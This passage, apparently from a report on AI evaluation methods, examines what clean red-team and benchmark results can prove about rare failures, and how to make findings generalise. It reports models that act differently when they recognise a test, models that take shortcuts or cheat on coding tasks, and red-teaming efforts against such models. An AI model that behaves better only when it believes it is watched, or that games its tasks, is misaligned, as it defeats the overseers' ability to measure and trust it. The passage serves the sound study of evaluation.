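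| Attempts, all without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% | Failures per million uses at that rate | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 uses would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | under 0.01% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, meaning one with no harmful answers, should change someone's mind. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a regulator is unsure whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run on AdvBench should cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Benchmarks of this size are therefore useful for common harms but nearly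 useless for rare ones.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but often they are not. If the 300 attempts are 30 basic requests in ten wordings each, a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per request and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 attempts count as about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to nearly 2%. Kaur calls this correction rough.

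Reports often leave out what a reader needs for such a calculation. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 said that four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't work out what share of the responses were harmful, which is what a user would experience. That share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Few ordinary users are trying to cause harm, so the comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks are a poor match for real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

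Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It takes about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds that much between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. If the team would break safe models 85% of the time instead of 10%, its failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To find out which case applies, a company has to test the team on one model known to be unsafe and another known to be safe. According to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports even the success rate on an unsafe model.

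A 300-task test can't reliably find some harmful behaviour that is common enough to matter. Before release, OpenAI replayed real tasks from its own employees through GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one coding task in 400. At that rate, a test of 300 such tasks would miss this behaviour 47% of the time.

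### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test will not show how a model behaves in real use if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in anonymised Codex logs. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

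A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it tested whether they would resist malicious instructions planted by an attacker. A model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's instruction has a reason to ignore it. The test cases matched real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help to rank them, though six models is a small sample.

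A test can also make a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But four days earlier, peralice had written that models lacked this kind of situational awareness, and that finding did not hold for the next release.

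Other evidence on how much it matters that models recognise tests is mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested far more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

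Counting such remarks misses models that recognise a test but don't mention it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK institute's researchers therefore count spontaneous remarks and also ask models to tell test transcripts from real ones. They suspect that some recognition is unavoidable, because a model given a high-stakes job that nobody would yet trust a model to do can reasonably conclude that the situation is not real.

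### What helps a finding travel

Vaccaro suggests registering a set of models and prompts. This would do more to prevent overclaiming if researchers drew the set at random from the range over which they expect the claim to hold. For example, they might draw ten models from all those released in the past year that score above a certain level on a benchmark, and draw the prompts in a similar way. Exceptions within the range would then count against the claim.

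If an effect appears in all five models that a team samples at random, up to 45% of the models it sampled from could still lack the effect, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 26% with ten models and 14% with twenty. Models from one company share training data and methods, so five of them give weaker evidence that an effect is general than five from different companies.

Researchers who test only one model can at least say so. The reporting checklist in *Frontier Lag* has three core items: the exact model version, the scope of the claim, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these would take about two sentences in most papers. Journals would have to enforce the checklist, and nobody has measured whether using it changes what readers conclude.

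Evaluators can keep findings up to date by repeating a study on each new model. With open code, this may take an afternoon. Thomas and colleagues plan to register a study for the next model, which builds the first repeat into the design. But an unchanged test becomes less useful with each repeat. OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, and old questions may have leaked into training data. If a new model cheats less on an old test, it may be more honest or only better at recognising that it is being tested. To check, evaluators can compare its scores on the old items with its scores on new ones of similar difficulty, much as they would compare public and secret questions.

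Independently built tests can show whether a score reflects an ability or the quirks of one benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions from psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities. The second condition is easy to forget in AI, where newer models tend to score higher on almost everything. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across models, but each also correlates at 0.9 with a law benchmark, they may measure little more than how advanced a model is.

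The builders of independent tests should work from a shared written definition without seeing each other's tasks. Kaur found that AdvBench and a similar benchmark cover a narrow and partly overlapping range of requests, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Independent tests are expensive to build, and they are most worthwhile when a decision depends on a broad ability such as hacking.

Single long cases in the real world are good for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. CRUX's App Store experiment was one such case. In another, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company let some of its staff use a model built for long tasks, then paused access after the model failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests before restoring limited access. But a single case gives little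 evidence of how often something happens, since one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%.

Replaying real requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, tests a model on a large number of realistic inputs. But people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked of the old one, and the model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies.

Only ordinary use supplies enough trials to rule out very rare failures. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without one, and someone has to be able to notice the failure when it happens. If the company's monitoring catches only half of such failures, three million uses with none detected show only that the rate is below two in a million. When a harm is too severe to allow even once, waiting for it to appear in real use is unacceptable. For these cases, Kaur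 advises basing the decision on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.
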